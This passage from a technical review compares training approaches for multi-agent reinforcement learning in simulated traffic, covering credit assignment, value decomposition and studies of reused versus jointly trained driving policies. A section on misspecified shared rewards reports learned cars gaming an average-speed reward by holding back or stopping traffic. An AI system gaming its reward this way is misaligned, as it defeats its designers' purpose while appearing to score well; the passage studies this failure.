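In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) also found no significant difference between the kinds of critic on most standard benchmark tasks. They warn that a critic that sees only the true state can bias the policy, particularly when agents have to gather information, as a driver does when edging forward to see past a parked truck. They recommend giving the critic both the true state and the agents' past observations.

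*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance agents lose by deciding separately. The agents planned maintenance for systems with four components, small enough to compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. On average, the learned policies were 0.3% worse than that plan when the system needed all four components, and 10.3% worse when any one was enough. In the second case, even the best method, which combined a central critic with parameter sharing, was 6.3% worse. That case is closer to the merge, where only one of the two cars has to yield.

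### Adding cars gradually

A curriculum starts with one or a few learning cars and adds more as they improve. With fewer policies changing at once, the first cars can learn to steer, brake and keep their distance in steadier traffic. Cars added later train alongside cars that already drive sensibly.

An example from Lowe and colleagues shows why starting with many learners can be hard. Agents choose at random between two actions and receive a reward only if they all pick the same one. Each additional agent halves the chance that a single trial moves their policies in the right direction.

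However, the instability returns when more cars start learning. *Quantum Frog* (2026), which uses a crossing game rather than traffic, adds a second learning frog in its fourth stage and gives each frog its own DQN. The paper predicts instability at that point for the reasons above, and the next stage switches to PPO with a central critic. Early stages can also teach habits that joint training then has to undo. For example, a car that starts among drivers who yield 95% of the time learns to go every time.

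### Is independent PPO enough?

Independent PPO did better in the first comparisons. On one hard StarCraft map, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported that it won 80% of battles, while an early version of MAPPO won none. Yu and colleagues later reported win rates of about 100% for MAPPO and 98% for independent PPO on the same map, so the original gap was probably due to how the early version was built and tuned. Sun and colleagues also found little difference between the two methods on four maps.

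In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, independent PPO and MAPPO scored about the same with two players, averaging 24.0 and 23.9 points out of 25. With five players, independent PPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0. A central critic may therefore matter more when many agents have to infer what the others know.

Recent driving studies often choose the simpler method. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), Wang, Rahmani and colleagues used independent PPO with one shared network to adapt a policy trained on Boston driving to Singapore. The share of simulated trips that reached their goal rose from 42% to over 90%. *CounterPlay* (2026) also starts from a shared policy trained with PPO on each car's own return.

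These results show that independent PPO can learn to drive despite the instability, though a central critic might do better. Wang and colleagues also penalized the network for moving away from its original policy, which had been trained on human driving. That probably made training more stable by limiting how much the traffic's behavior could change.

### Does policy reuse avoid the problem?

When one car trains among scripted drivers, its environment stays stable during training because those drivers never change. Old experience stays valid, and the single-agent convergence proof can apply. But the other drivers' policies change once, when copies of the car's policy go on the road, and by then the car has stopped learning. In Köprülü and Yıldız's merging scenario, the policy trained among scripted drivers crashed far more often after that change.

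Joint training spreads the change in the other cars' behavior over many updates and lets the cars adapt after each one. Reusing one policy can still be better if the copies drive much like the scripted cars it trained with, but stable training isn't evidence that they do.

### Conventions that strangers don't share

A shared network that observes whether its car is on the ramp or in the main lane could learn either that the ramp car goes first or that the main-lane car does. Each rule is a best response to itself and earns an average of 0.75. Which one the network learns may depend on its random starting weights. Traffic law settles many such questions, but not, for example, how large a gap signals that a driver is letting someone in.

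Suppose two companies' fleets have learned opposite rules. When a car from the "ramp first" fleet is on the ramp and a car from the other fleet is in the main lane, both go and each gets −5. When the positions are reversed, both yield and each gets 0. The average is −2.5, even though each fleet earns 0.75 among its own cars.

Researchers can detect this problem with cross-play, in which they train policies in separate runs, often identical except for the random seed, and then test them together. If the policies do much worse together than with copies of themselves, they have probably learned incompatible conventions. Lanctot and colleagues ran a test of this kind by swapping partners in laser tag. A good result is only partly reassuring, because runs that differ only in their seed use the same reward and training method, while another company's cars may differ in both.

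In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy by self-play and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, among scripted cars it had not trained with. When the policy's car pulled out to pass and met an oncoming car, both sometimes braked in time but then stayed where they were. Such standoffs and cars that stopped in tight turns blocked the policy in 17% of test scenarios.

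Training a policy with more varied partners should make it less dependent on one convention. Lowe and colleagues proposed training several policies for each agent and picking one at random for each episode. Sisask and colleagues instead varied the reward, so that some of their simulated drivers avoided collisions above all else while others largely ignored them, but this did not prevent the standoffs in CARLA.

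## Working out which car deserves the reward or the blame

Suppose a car on a busy highway brakes late. The car behind it has to brake harder, the next one harder still, and half a minute later traffic stops several hundred meters back. By then the first car has driven on, and its reward has dropped only slightly for the brief loss of speed. The cars in the jam lose far more reward, although none of them caused it.

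Tracing the jam back to the first car is a credit assignment problem. It would remain even if all the other cars stopped learning, because their actions would still affect the same rewards. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) argues that the problem arises whenever one agent's reward depends on what others do, though researchers often associate it with rewards that a whole team shares. For example, a traffic light that clears its own queue as fast as possible may send too many cars to the next intersection. The controller there then gets a bad reward, which doesn't show whether its own choices were at fault.

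Designers of joint training can give car $i$ its own reward, the average over all $N$ cars, or a mix of the two with a weight $w$:

$$r_i, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j, \qquad (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar r$$

Gujgiczer and Szabó's intersection study, for example, uses half of each.

### What averaging costs

Suppose one action changes a car's own reward by $d$, and each car's reward also varies by chance with standard deviation $s$, independently of the others. In the car's own reward, the signal-to-noise ratio is $d/s$. Averaging divides the effect by $N$ but the noise only by $\sqrt{N}$, because independent ups and downs partly cancel:

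$$\frac{d/N}{s/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{d}{s\sqrt{N}}$$

Repeating the action $n$ times and averaging the results multiplies the ratio of effect to noise by $\sqrt{n}$. A car that learns from the cars' average reward therefore needs $N$ times as many samples to detect the effect equally clearly. Summing the rewards instead of averaging them makes no difference, because it scales the effect and the noise equally.

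With $d = 1$ and $s = 2$, a car needs 16 samples of its own reward before the effect is twice the size of the noise. It needs 64 samples of a four-car average and 1,600 samples of a 100-car average.

Real traffic can be worse than this, because rain or a lane closure slows every car at once, and that shared noise doesn't cancel when rewards are averaged. If the correlation between any two cars' rewards is 0.1, learning from the 100-car average takes about 1,090 times as many samples as learning from the car's own reward, rather than 100 times. A critic can subtract the part of the shared noise it can predict.

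*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) reaches a similar result for policy-gradient learning, the family that includes PPO. Its method counts car $j$'s reward toward car $i$'s action only from the moment the action could have affected $j$. If a braking wave takes ten seconds to reach the tenth car back, that car's rewards in the first nine seconds don't count toward the action that started the wave. The paper's bound on the number of samples falls by a factor of $N$ if the agents never affect each other, and doesn't fall at all if every agent affects every other immediately.

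In a foraging game, independent PPO scored 0.89 with this method, compared with 0.66 using each agent's own reward and 0.68 using the shared reward. But the method did not improve results in a StarCraft-like game. It also assumes that each agent can tell from its own observations which agents might affect it, but a driver often can't see the start of a braking wave.

### What a car's own reward leaves out

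Suppose that cutting into a gap late raises a car's own reward by 1 and lowers the reward of each of the five cars behind it by 0.4. The total reward falls by 1, but a car trained on its own reward learns fairly reliably to cut in late after about 16 samples, and more samples make this mistake more certain. The average reward over 100 cars correctly falls, but only by 0.01, so detecting the change again takes 1,600 samples.

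Mixing a car's own reward with the average doesn't automatically fix this. With 100 cars and equal weights, cutting in still changes the mixed reward by 0.5 − 0.005, or about +0.5. The weight on the average would have to exceed 99% before cutting in lowered the mixed reward, because the average divides the harm by 100 while the car's own gain counts in full. To count the harm in full too, a designer has to add up the other cars' losses rather than average them.

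Joint training alone doesn't penalize a car for the harm it causes other cars either. If every car learns from its own reward, the followers may learn to leave smaller gaps, but the car that cuts in still receives no penalty for its effect on them.

### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

Difference rewards keep the aim of helping everyone and remove much of the noise. In the form that Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, give, each agent's reward is

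$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

where $G(z)$ is the total reward and $G(z_{-i})$ is what the total would have been without agent $i$. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so an action that raises $D_i$ raises the total by the same amount. The rewards of cars that $i$ doesn't affect appear in both terms and cancel.

One of their test problems gives a resource with $x$ users and capacity $\psi$ a value of $xe^{-x/\psi}$. Suppose a driver can become the twelfth car in one lane or the second car in another, and each lane has a capacity of 6. The crowded lane would then be worth 1.62 and the emptier one 1.43, so a driver rewarded with the value of its lane picks the crowded one. But joining the crowded lane lowers its value by 0.13, while joining the emptier one raises its value by 0.59. Difference rewards are based on these changes, so they lead the driver to pick the emptier lane.

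Malialis and colleagues compared individual, shared and difference rewards with 100 learning agents and six resources. Difference rewards outperformed the other two but never reached the best possible total. A reward that also grouped neighboring resources did reach it. That total requires 70 of the agents to crowd into one resource so that the other five stay uncongested, which shows that some drivers can fare very badly under a shared objective.

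The hard part is computing $G(z_{-i})$. In the lane example, subtracting one car from the count is enough, but a driving simulator has to rerun the traffic without the car, once for each learner. Some versions keep the car and replace its action with a default. The result then depends on the default chosen, and "hold your speed" and "yield" can give quite different results at a merge.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both problems with a method known as COMA. Its central critic estimates the return $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ lists all the cars' actions. Each car's action is then compared with the car's own average behavior, with the other cars' actions held fixed:

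$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is what car $i$ has observed and done so far. In the merge game from earlier, with the two payoffs added together, the cars earn 1.5 if one goes and the other yields, 0 if both yield and −10 if both go. Suppose A goes half the time and B yields. The average payoff over A's two choices is 0.75, so going gets a credit of +0.75 and yielding gets −0.75. If B goes instead, the average is −4.25, and going gets −5.75.

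Now suppose two other cars collide elsewhere at the same moment, lowering the team reward by 10. The raw team reward for A's successful merge is then −8.5, which penalizes A for a crash it didn't cause. The counterfactual credit is still +0.75, because the crash lowers both terms equally.

COMA's critic outputs one value for each action of a single car, given the actions of the others. With ten cars and five actions each, it needs 5 outputs instead of nearly 10 million. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as computing difference rewards from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. The accuracy of the credit therefore depends on the accuracy of the critic. For example, COMA can blame a car for braking late only if the critic has learned that late braking leads to a jam half a minute later.

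### Splitting the team's value among the cars

Value decomposition starts from the team's return and learns how to divide it. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest version, VDN, which approximates the team's value by a sum:

$$Q_{tot} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Training uses only the team reward, and the network learns each car's value $Q_i$ from it. On the road, each car picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. Together, these choices maximize the sum of the $Q_i$ values, so the cars need no central controller.

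Sunehag and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call the lazy agent problem. When one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments tend to hinder the first and lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. In traffic, the lazy agent could be a car that waits on the ramp because every attempt to merge has slowed the highway.

QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible rule. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mixing network that combines the individual values in any way that satisfies

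$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Raising one car's value can never lower the team's value, so each car can still choose its own actions. The mixing network sees the full state during training, and developers can discard it afterwards.

The extra flexibility can make the learned values more accurate. In a small test game, the first player chooses between a safe branch that always gives a reward of 7 and a branch that gives 8 if both players then pick the right action, but at most 1 otherwise. VDN estimated the reward of 8 as only 6.51 and took the safe branch, while QMIX learned the correct value. QMIX also beat VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning in StarCraft battles.

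Merging is difficult for both VDN and QMIX. Rashid and colleagues note that QMIX can't exactly represent situations in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment, as it does in the merge game. If A and B try all four combinations equally often, the closest sum VDN can fit gives 3.25 to both yielding, −1.75 to one car going and −6.75 to both going, so both cars yield and neither moves. QMIX's closest fit gives 1 to all three outcomes without a crash, but to keep the crash at −10 it must assign each car a higher value for yielding than for going, so again both yield.

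### Mixing in the neighbors' rewards

Most drivers want to reach their own destinations, so a single team reward describes traffic poorly. In 2021, Peng, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, proposed mixing each car's reward with that of the cars near it:

$$r_i^C = \cos(\varphi)\, r_i + \sin(\varphi)\, r_i^N$$

Here $r_i^N$ is the average reward of the cars within a set distance of car $i$. The angle $\varphi$ comes from social psychology, where it measures how a person weighs their own gains against someone else's. At 0° a car is rewarded only for its own results, at 90° it is rewarded only for its neighbors' results, and at negative angles its reward rises when theirs falls.

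In a preliminary test, each car had a random angle, which the policy received as an input. The success rate peaked at a particular angle, but finding that angle by hand in every new scene would be laborious, so Coordinated Policy Optimization learns it. The cars share one network and draw their angles from a normal distribution. An inner loop improves the policy on the mixed reward. An outer loop then adjusts the distribution's mean and spread so that the inner loop's updates raise the average reward of all the cars.

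Peng and colleagues tested the method in five scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, where learned policies drove all the cars. The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their goals for each reward used in training.

| Scene | Cars at start | Own reward | Neighbors' average | Average of all cars | Learned mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 30 | 60.5 | 66.8 | 0 | 79.0 |
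| Tollgate | 40 | 82.9 | 57.3 | 0 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 20 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0 | 79.7 |
| Parking lot | 10 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 0 | 65.0 |

The learned mix did best everywhere, but its lead over the selfish reward was large only at the intersection, where the cars must decide who goes first. In the roundabout, the lead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

Peng and colleagues attribute the zero scores to the difficulty of connecting one car's behavior with the average reward of all the cars. This fits the noise calculation, since each training run had only about a million steps and 40 cars would need 40 times as many samples. But the parking lot also scored zero, and it started with only 10 cars, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

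The method still penalizes a car too little for harm that spreads over several cars. In the cutting-in example, the five followers' average loss is only 0.4, so cutting in raises the car's reward unless $\varphi$ exceeds about 68°. A jam outside the neighborhood doesn't lower the car's reward until it affects cars nearby.

Later work has tried other ways to get cars to take each other into account. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (2023) replaced the central step that adjusts the angles with communication between the cars. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) separated credit from blame. A car earns credit when its action makes a helpful action by another car more likely. It gets blame when its action creates more risk than a safer alternative would have, judged by the worst quarter of the futures that a learned model predicts. Reducing the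 risk to one car doesn't cancel the blame for endangering another.

Teng and colleagues tested CARGO on highway merges in which cars with learned policies shared the road with scripted ones. In the densest traffic, with four or five of each, all the ramp cars merged without a collision in 31% of episodes, compared with 12% for MAPPO. Crashes occurred in 4.7% of episodes, compared with 11% for MAPPO. In the remaining 64% or so of CARGO's episodes, no car crashed but at least one ramp car failed to merge. CARGO also checks every policy update against safety limits, so better credit assignment explains only part of its improvement over MAPPO.

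### When the shared reward measures the wrong thing

Even perfect credit assignment would produce bad driving if the shared reward were badly chosen. Many studies have used average speed to measure traffic flow. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) showed in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* that a learning agent can game this measure on an open road network, one that vehicles enter and leave.

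The average speed covers only the vehicles already on the simulated road. If a learned car slows down just after entering, it keeps the cars behind it from entering, so they aren't counted. The cars ahead get more room and speed up. Suppose a stretch of road holds ten cars at 10 meters per second, and the slow car reduces this to five cars at 18. The average speed rises by 80%, but the flow, which is proportional to the number of cars times their speed, falls by 10%.

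Cui and colleagues simulated a highway with a single on-ramp, where 10% of the vehicles entering on the main road were automated and one central policy controlled up to five of them at a time. The policies they compared differed only in their reward.

| Reward | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles entering per hour | Vehicles leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulated human drivers only) | 7.3 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
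| Average speed | 19.3 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Vehicles leaving | 16.2 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

Rewarding speed produced the fastest traffic, but 11% fewer vehicles got through than with human drivers alone. Cui and colleagues recommend measuring outflow, the number of vehicles that leave per hour, because holding cars back eventually reduces it. Holding cars back wouldn't work in DeepTraffic, where the number of cars is fixed.

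A different failure appeared when each automated car used a shared network to act on its own observations and was rewarded at every time step with the average speed of all the traffic. A car received no more reward once it left the road, so it could collect more by staying. One car stopped and let the merging vehicles pass at full speed, which allowed it to keep collecting reward from their speed. Outflow dropped to 271 vehicles an hour, about 17% of the human level.

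Adding a bonus for leaving the road raised outflow to 1,745. Keeping the bonus but replacing the shared speed reward with a penalty for each car's own time on the road raised it to 1,772. The best result, 1,797, came from keeping the bonus and weighting the time penalty at 80% and the shared speed reward at 20%. With the bonus in place, sharing some of the reward therefore added only about 1%.

The same kind of failure appears in research on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its reward while defeating the reward's purpose. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) lists average velocity as a faulty substitute for commute time. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a car driven by a learned policy stops permanently on the ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast but blocks the cars behind it.

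### What a single learner's reward has to include

Single-agent training avoids dividing credit among a team, because only one car learns and the scripted cars need no reward. The training method still has to determine which of that car's earlier actions led to a result, but the discounted return and the critic handle that.

When only one car is learning, its reward must still penalize the harm it does to others. A car that earns reward only for its own speed and safety learns to cut in whenever the scripted driver behind will brake. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) trains several cars, but its 5-point penalty for making another car brake hard would work equally well for a single learner. The penalty for a collision is 5 or 10 points. The joint reward also drops by one point for every sudden stop within 50 meters of the merge, whichever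 car caused it.

A penalty for hard braking doesn't account for the harm that gentle slowing can cause. If the car behind the learner slows only a little, but the disturbance grows until traffic stops 20 cars back, the learner receives no penalty. Difference rewards could account for this harm, and they take less computation here than in joint training. The developer can run the same scripted traffic again without the learner and penalize the learner for the delay it caused. This requires one extra simulation per episode instead of one per car.

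The developer's estimate of how much a move harms other drivers is accurate only for the drivers present when it was measured. An IDM driver brakes early and smoothly, so cutting in front of one does little harm. If copies of the learner follow more closely or brake later, the same move harms them more after policy reuse, and the copies have no way to learn this.

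## Direct comparisons in small traffic simulators

A developer can measure how poorly copies of one driving policy work together by comparing them in simulation with cars that trained together. Few researchers have done this. Their results range from almost no difference in speed to less than half as many crashes for the jointly trained cars, and much of that range comes from how they set up the tests.

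### A highway without crashes

Schutera and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in DeepTraffic, where a car can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. A built-in safety system slows any car that gets too close to another, so the cars don't crash, and the score is just the average speed of all the learned cars.

The researchers first tuned the network and training settings with a single learned car. They tried 15 random configurations and improved the best five over six rounds of an evolutionary search, which raised the best speed score from 64.1 to 67.9 mph. They used the resulting settings for both strategies, each with up to 11 learned cars. The jointly trained cars shared one network. The researchers evaluated each arrangement five times.

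Under both strategies, average speed fell when the first extra learned cars joined, then rose as more joined. The fitted lines rise by 0.342 mph per added car for reuse and 0.379 mph for joint training. Over ten added cars, the difference is 0.37 mph, or about half a percent of the speed the tuned car reached alone.

Repeated evaluations of the same arrangement differed by up to about 0.5 mph. A line fitted through many averages varies less than a single evaluation, so the difference in slopes could still be more than test noise. But the repeats changed only the test traffic, so they don't show how much the speeds would vary if the researchers retrained the networks. All the reuse results come from copies of one network.

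The rise in speed isn't evidence of cooperation either, because each added learned car replaces one of DeepTraffic's random drivers. Having fewer erratic drivers could raise speeds even if the learned cars never adapt to each other. Schutera and colleagues think the initial drop probably happened because they had tuned the settings for one car.

Schutera and colleagues also counted how often a learned car got stuck in congestion. This happened more often as the number of learned cars grew, even though average speed rose. Most of the extra incidents were mild slowdowns, while the number in which a car was boxed in on all sides stayed at around 50. The researchers conclude that the learned cars had become good at leaving a jam before it closed around them.

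The two strategies may have come out so close partly because one of the tuned settings kept the share of random actions at 86% or higher throughout training. If all the learning cars explored at that rate, a car in joint training was surrounded by drivers that behaved almost randomly, much like the traffic in single-agent training. The rate was only 22% during testing, so neither strategy had prepared the cars for the drivers they met there.

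The safety system also hides the kind of failure that Köprülü and Yıldız found, in which copies ran into each other, because in DeepTraffic such a conflict can only reduce speed. Schutera and colleagues describe the two strategies as performing about equally, but they predict that joint training will become inevitable as more learned cars are on the roads. A gap of half a percent is weak support for that prediction. They do recommend testing higher shares of learned cars, with settings tuned for joint training.

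### Four cars at a yield sign

Gujgiczer and Szabó simulated an intersection where two roads cross, traffic on one has to yield, and cars can collide. A separate controller steers, so the policy only controls speed. They trained one car with DQN among at least ten scripted cars, then put four cars using copies of its policy at an intersection with no scripted cars. They also trained four cars jointly, first with DQN and then with several versions of PPO.

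Each row of the table covers 100 test episodes. The cars made five decisions per second, except in the last row, where they made one.

| Policy | Cars scored | Episodes without a collision | Average number of cars reaching their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN trained alone, in scripted traffic | 1 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Four copies of that policy | 4 | 12% | 1.85 |
| DQN trained jointly | 4 | 17% | 2.19 |
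| PPO trained jointly | 4 | 62% | 2.05 |
| The same, with random destinations | 4 | 40% | 2.04 |
| The same, with a new reward | 4 | 48% | 2.93 |
| The same, with a larger network | 4 | 58% | 3.08 |
| PPO with a curriculum | 4 | 81% | 3.14 |

The drop from 55% to 12% is weaker evidence against policy reuse than it appears, because most of it comes from counting four cars instead of one. An episode with four cars fails if any of them crashes. If each car avoids a collision 55% of the time, independently of the others, all four do so in only 9% of episodes. Under the same assumption, 12% for four cars corresponds to about 59% per car, slightly better than the original car's 55%.

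The cars aren't independent, because with no scripted traffic every crash between vehicles involves at least two of them. The share of cars that reached their goal is easier to compare. It fell from 55% to 46%, about one and a half standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in a result). On these numbers, copying may have done only modest harm.

Copying the policy may have done more harm than the results show, because the copies had far fewer cars to avoid than the original did. But the scripted cars sometimes adjusted their speed to avoid a car that was rushing through, which the copies had never learned to do.

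Cars trained jointly with DQN, the same algorithm used to train the copied policy, avoided collisions in 17% of episodes, against 12% for the copies. With 100 episodes each, that gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The difference in arrivals, 2.19 cars against 1.85, is stronger evidence at roughly two standard errors, but the gain is still small.

Gujgiczer and Szabó blame the reward. A car could earn as much for one time step at high speed as for reaching its destination, so the car trained alone learned to accelerate through the intersection regardless of what the other cars did. In every test episode, it either arrived or crashed before time ran out. The jointly trained DQN cars behaved almost the same way, even though each received the average reward of all four.

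Switching to PPO raised the share of collision-free episodes to 62%, partly because some cars stopped entering the intersection. An average of 2.05 cars arrived per episode, slightly below the DQN figure. The average would have been at least 2.48 if all four cars had arrived in every collision-free episode. The collision rate alone would therefore have made this policy look much better than it was.

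Gujgiczer and Szabó then cut the reward's speed bonus to a tenth of its old value and applied it over a wider range of speeds. Average arrivals rose from 2.04 to 2.93, the largest single gain in the series. A developer could make the same change for a car that trains alone, but Gujgiczer and Szabó didn't report trying it.

### A curriculum that starts with one car

The best policy came from a three-stage curriculum. First, one car learned to reach random destinations in light scripted traffic, until it succeeded in 100% of tests. Next, four cars trained together on an even mix of individual and average reward, with no collision penalty. Afterward, 69% of episodes were free of collisions, with 2.37 arrivals on average. Restoring the collision penalty in the final stage raised the share of collision-free episodes to 81% and average arrivals to 3.14.

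So the most successful jointly trained policy started as a single-agent policy. Testing four copies of the first-stage policy at the same intersection would have shown how much the joint stages added, but Gujgiczer and Szabó don't report that test. The 100% score can't replace it, because the first stage had so little traffic.

The algorithm, reward, network size, destinations and decision rate all changed between the 12% and 81% results, so the rise doesn't measure the benefit of training the cars together. The one comparison that kept the algorithm the same gave 12% and 17%, and even there the reward was different.

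### One learner or four on the same highway

An earlier experiment by the same group is much better controlled. Gujgiczer, Szabó and Bécsi (2023) compared single- and multi-agent learning on a simulated three-lane highway that always held 20 cars (*Egy- és multiágenses Megerősítéses Tanulás összehasonlítása HighwayEnv környezetben*, a Hungarian conference paper). They trained one policy with a single learner and another with four learners sharing a network. The other cars were scripted and followed the IDM and MOBIL models.

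Both policies used double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate returns. They had the same network design, reward function and number of training episodes (35,000). Each car received only its own reward. The reward function favored speeds between 20 and 30 meters per second and keeping right, and it penalized collisions.

The researchers then installed each policy in 1, 4, 8 or 12 of the 20 cars and ran 100 episodes. They repeated the experiment with richer observations, which included each nearby car's target heading and so gave some warning of its next move. The table shows the number of collisions.

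| Learned cars out of 20 | One learner in training | Four learners in training | One learner, richer observations | Four learners, richer observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| 8 | 55 | 32 | 45 | 16 |
| 12 | 79 | 46 | 79 | 51 |

The jointly trained policy had fewer collisions in all eight comparisons. With a single learned car, the gap of 5 against 2 could be chance. With four or more learned cars, every gap is at least about 2.8 standard errors, which is too large to be explained by having too few test episodes.

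These numbers also have to be corrected for the number of learned cars, because each additional one is another chance for a crash. If each copy of the policy that was trained alone crashed independently in 5% of episodes, there would be about 19 collisions with 4 copies, 34 with 8 and 46 with 12. The actual figures were 30, 55 and 79, which suggests that copies were more dangerous to each other than scripted cars were.

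But this calculation rests on only five crashes. If the true rate for one car were 8%, independent crashes would give totals of about 28, 49 and 63 for four, eight and 12 copies, and only the result with 12 copies would be clearly higher. With the richer observations, four copies crashed 15 times, fewer than the 25 or so expected if crashes were independent, and eight copies crashed about as often as expected. So the evidence that copies clash is strongest when they make up 60% of the traffic. The advantage of joint training doesn't depend on this calculation, since both policies drove the same number of cars.

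Gujgiczer and colleagues had expected the jointly trained cars to drive selfishly, because they had no shared reward. They think the collision penalty and the varied behavior the cars encountered in training made the policy more robust. The jointly trained cars also drove more slowly, which probably prevented some crashes. With four or more learned cars, they still earned a higher average reward, which includes the speed bonus, so their slower driving wasn't just excessive caution.

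With the basic observations and one learned car, the policy trained alone earned slightly more than the jointly trained policy, 24.56 against 23.94, as the best-response account predicts. With the richer observations, the jointly trained policy earned more even with one learned car, 22.33 against 20.91. A true best response to scripted traffic can't earn less than another policy in that traffic, so the policy trained alone must not have been one. It also earned less than it had with the basic observations, although it could have ignored the extra inputs.

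The researchers report no repeated runs, so the comparison effectively rests on two pairs of networks, one for each kind of observation. Some of the gap between the strategies may therefore come from chance differences between training runs. The amount of data may matter too. Four cars fed their experience into the shared network, so joint training could have produced up to four times as much experience over the same 35,000 episodes.

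Even with these doubts, this is the best evidence among the small studies that joint training helps, but it doesn't show that joint training makes the cars safe. The jointly trained policy was trained with four learned cars on the road, and it crashed in about half of the episodes when there were 12. Gujgiczer and colleagues note that even two collisions in 100 episodes would be unacceptable in real traffic, although some starting positions made a crash unavoidable.

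### Comparisons that leave out the copies

Some studies compare a policy trained alone with one trained alongside other learning cars, but never test several copies of the solo-trained policy together. Yan and Liu trained both kinds of policy with the same reward and five random seeds, then tested each in a single merging car. When the other cars held a constant speed whatever happened, the two policies collided about equally often, averaging 15.6 and 15.4 collisions in 500 merges.

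In replayed traffic from a California highway, the policy trained alone averaged 3.6 collisions in 100 merges and the jointly trained one had none. The jointly trained car also had a much smoother ride, with an average jerk of 0.73 m/s³, compared with 4.07 for the car trained alone and 2.63 for the human drivers in the recordings. Joint training may thus produce a better individual car, at least in this merge.

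The AutoDRIVE study, by contrast, seems to favor training alone. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Autonomous Vehicles*, Samak, Samak and Krovi (2023) simulated small robot cars crossing a four-way intersection. They trained one car alone and a group of cars together, using PPO with the same reward and network design for both. The car trained alone usually crossed safely, while the cars trained together succeeded much less often.

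The joint policy's lower success rate might come from its harder task, the training strategy or both, so it is very weak evidence about the strategies. In the single-agent case, the other cars followed a simple rule and all the cars restarted together, so each attempt was nearly the same. In the joint case, each car restarted at its own time, so the situations varied widely. Samak and colleagues tested each policy only in the conditions it had trained for. The cars also ran at a fixed 80% throttle and could only steer, so none could slow down to let another through.

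*TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that cars trained in a "single-agent" environment do badly in a "multi-agent" one. The paper uses "single-agent" to mean an empty road and "multi-agent" to mean one learner surrounded by cars that react realistically but don't learn. Both are single-agent training by the definitions used here. The result therefore shows that a car needs to practice in traffic, but not that the other cars need to learn too.

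Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, trained several learning cars together in the CARLA simulator. They compared six algorithms and tested the policies both among other cars and alone, but they did not train any policy alone. Their results still show how much performance depends on the algorithm. At the roundabout, with other cars present, the rate of collisions with roadside objects ranged from 0 to 0.9 across the algorithms, on a scale from 0 to 1.

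The ranking of algorithms also changes between studies. PPO clearly beat DQN in Gujgiczer and Szabó's yield-sign scenario, but Sharif and Marijan rated DQN above PPO overall. A comparison that uses DQN for the car trained alone and PPO for the cars trained together could therefore favor either strategy because of the algorithms alone.

Sharif and Marijan also found that removing the other cars didn't always help. With the TD3 algorithm, the car's rate of collisions with roadside objects was zero when it drove through the roundabout among other cars and 0.59 when it drove alone. A policy trained among other cars can apparently come to depend on them, so a fair comparison should also test jointly trained cars outside their usual traffic.

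### Copies in a drone race

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several training methods using racing drones rather than cars. Each race had one to eight drones, all using identical policies. The tests covered four policies per method, in 64 races each. In four-drone races, the single-agent policies had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

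Independent PPO, in which the drones learned together, did better. Drones from the same training run could race each other without colliding because they had learned to coordinate, but when copies of a single policy raced each other, only about 60% of races were completed. Policies trained against a varied league of opponents held up much better as the number of drones changed.

Racing rewards pushing ahead, and several drones converge on one gate at the start, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about ordinary driving. But it shows that training separate networks together isn't enough if developers later install just one of them in every vehicle.

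### What a fair test has to hold equal

None of the road studies controls for every factor that matters. All five studies in the table used the same basic algorithm for the two strategies the table compares. For Gujgiczer and Szabó, the table covers only the DQN policies.

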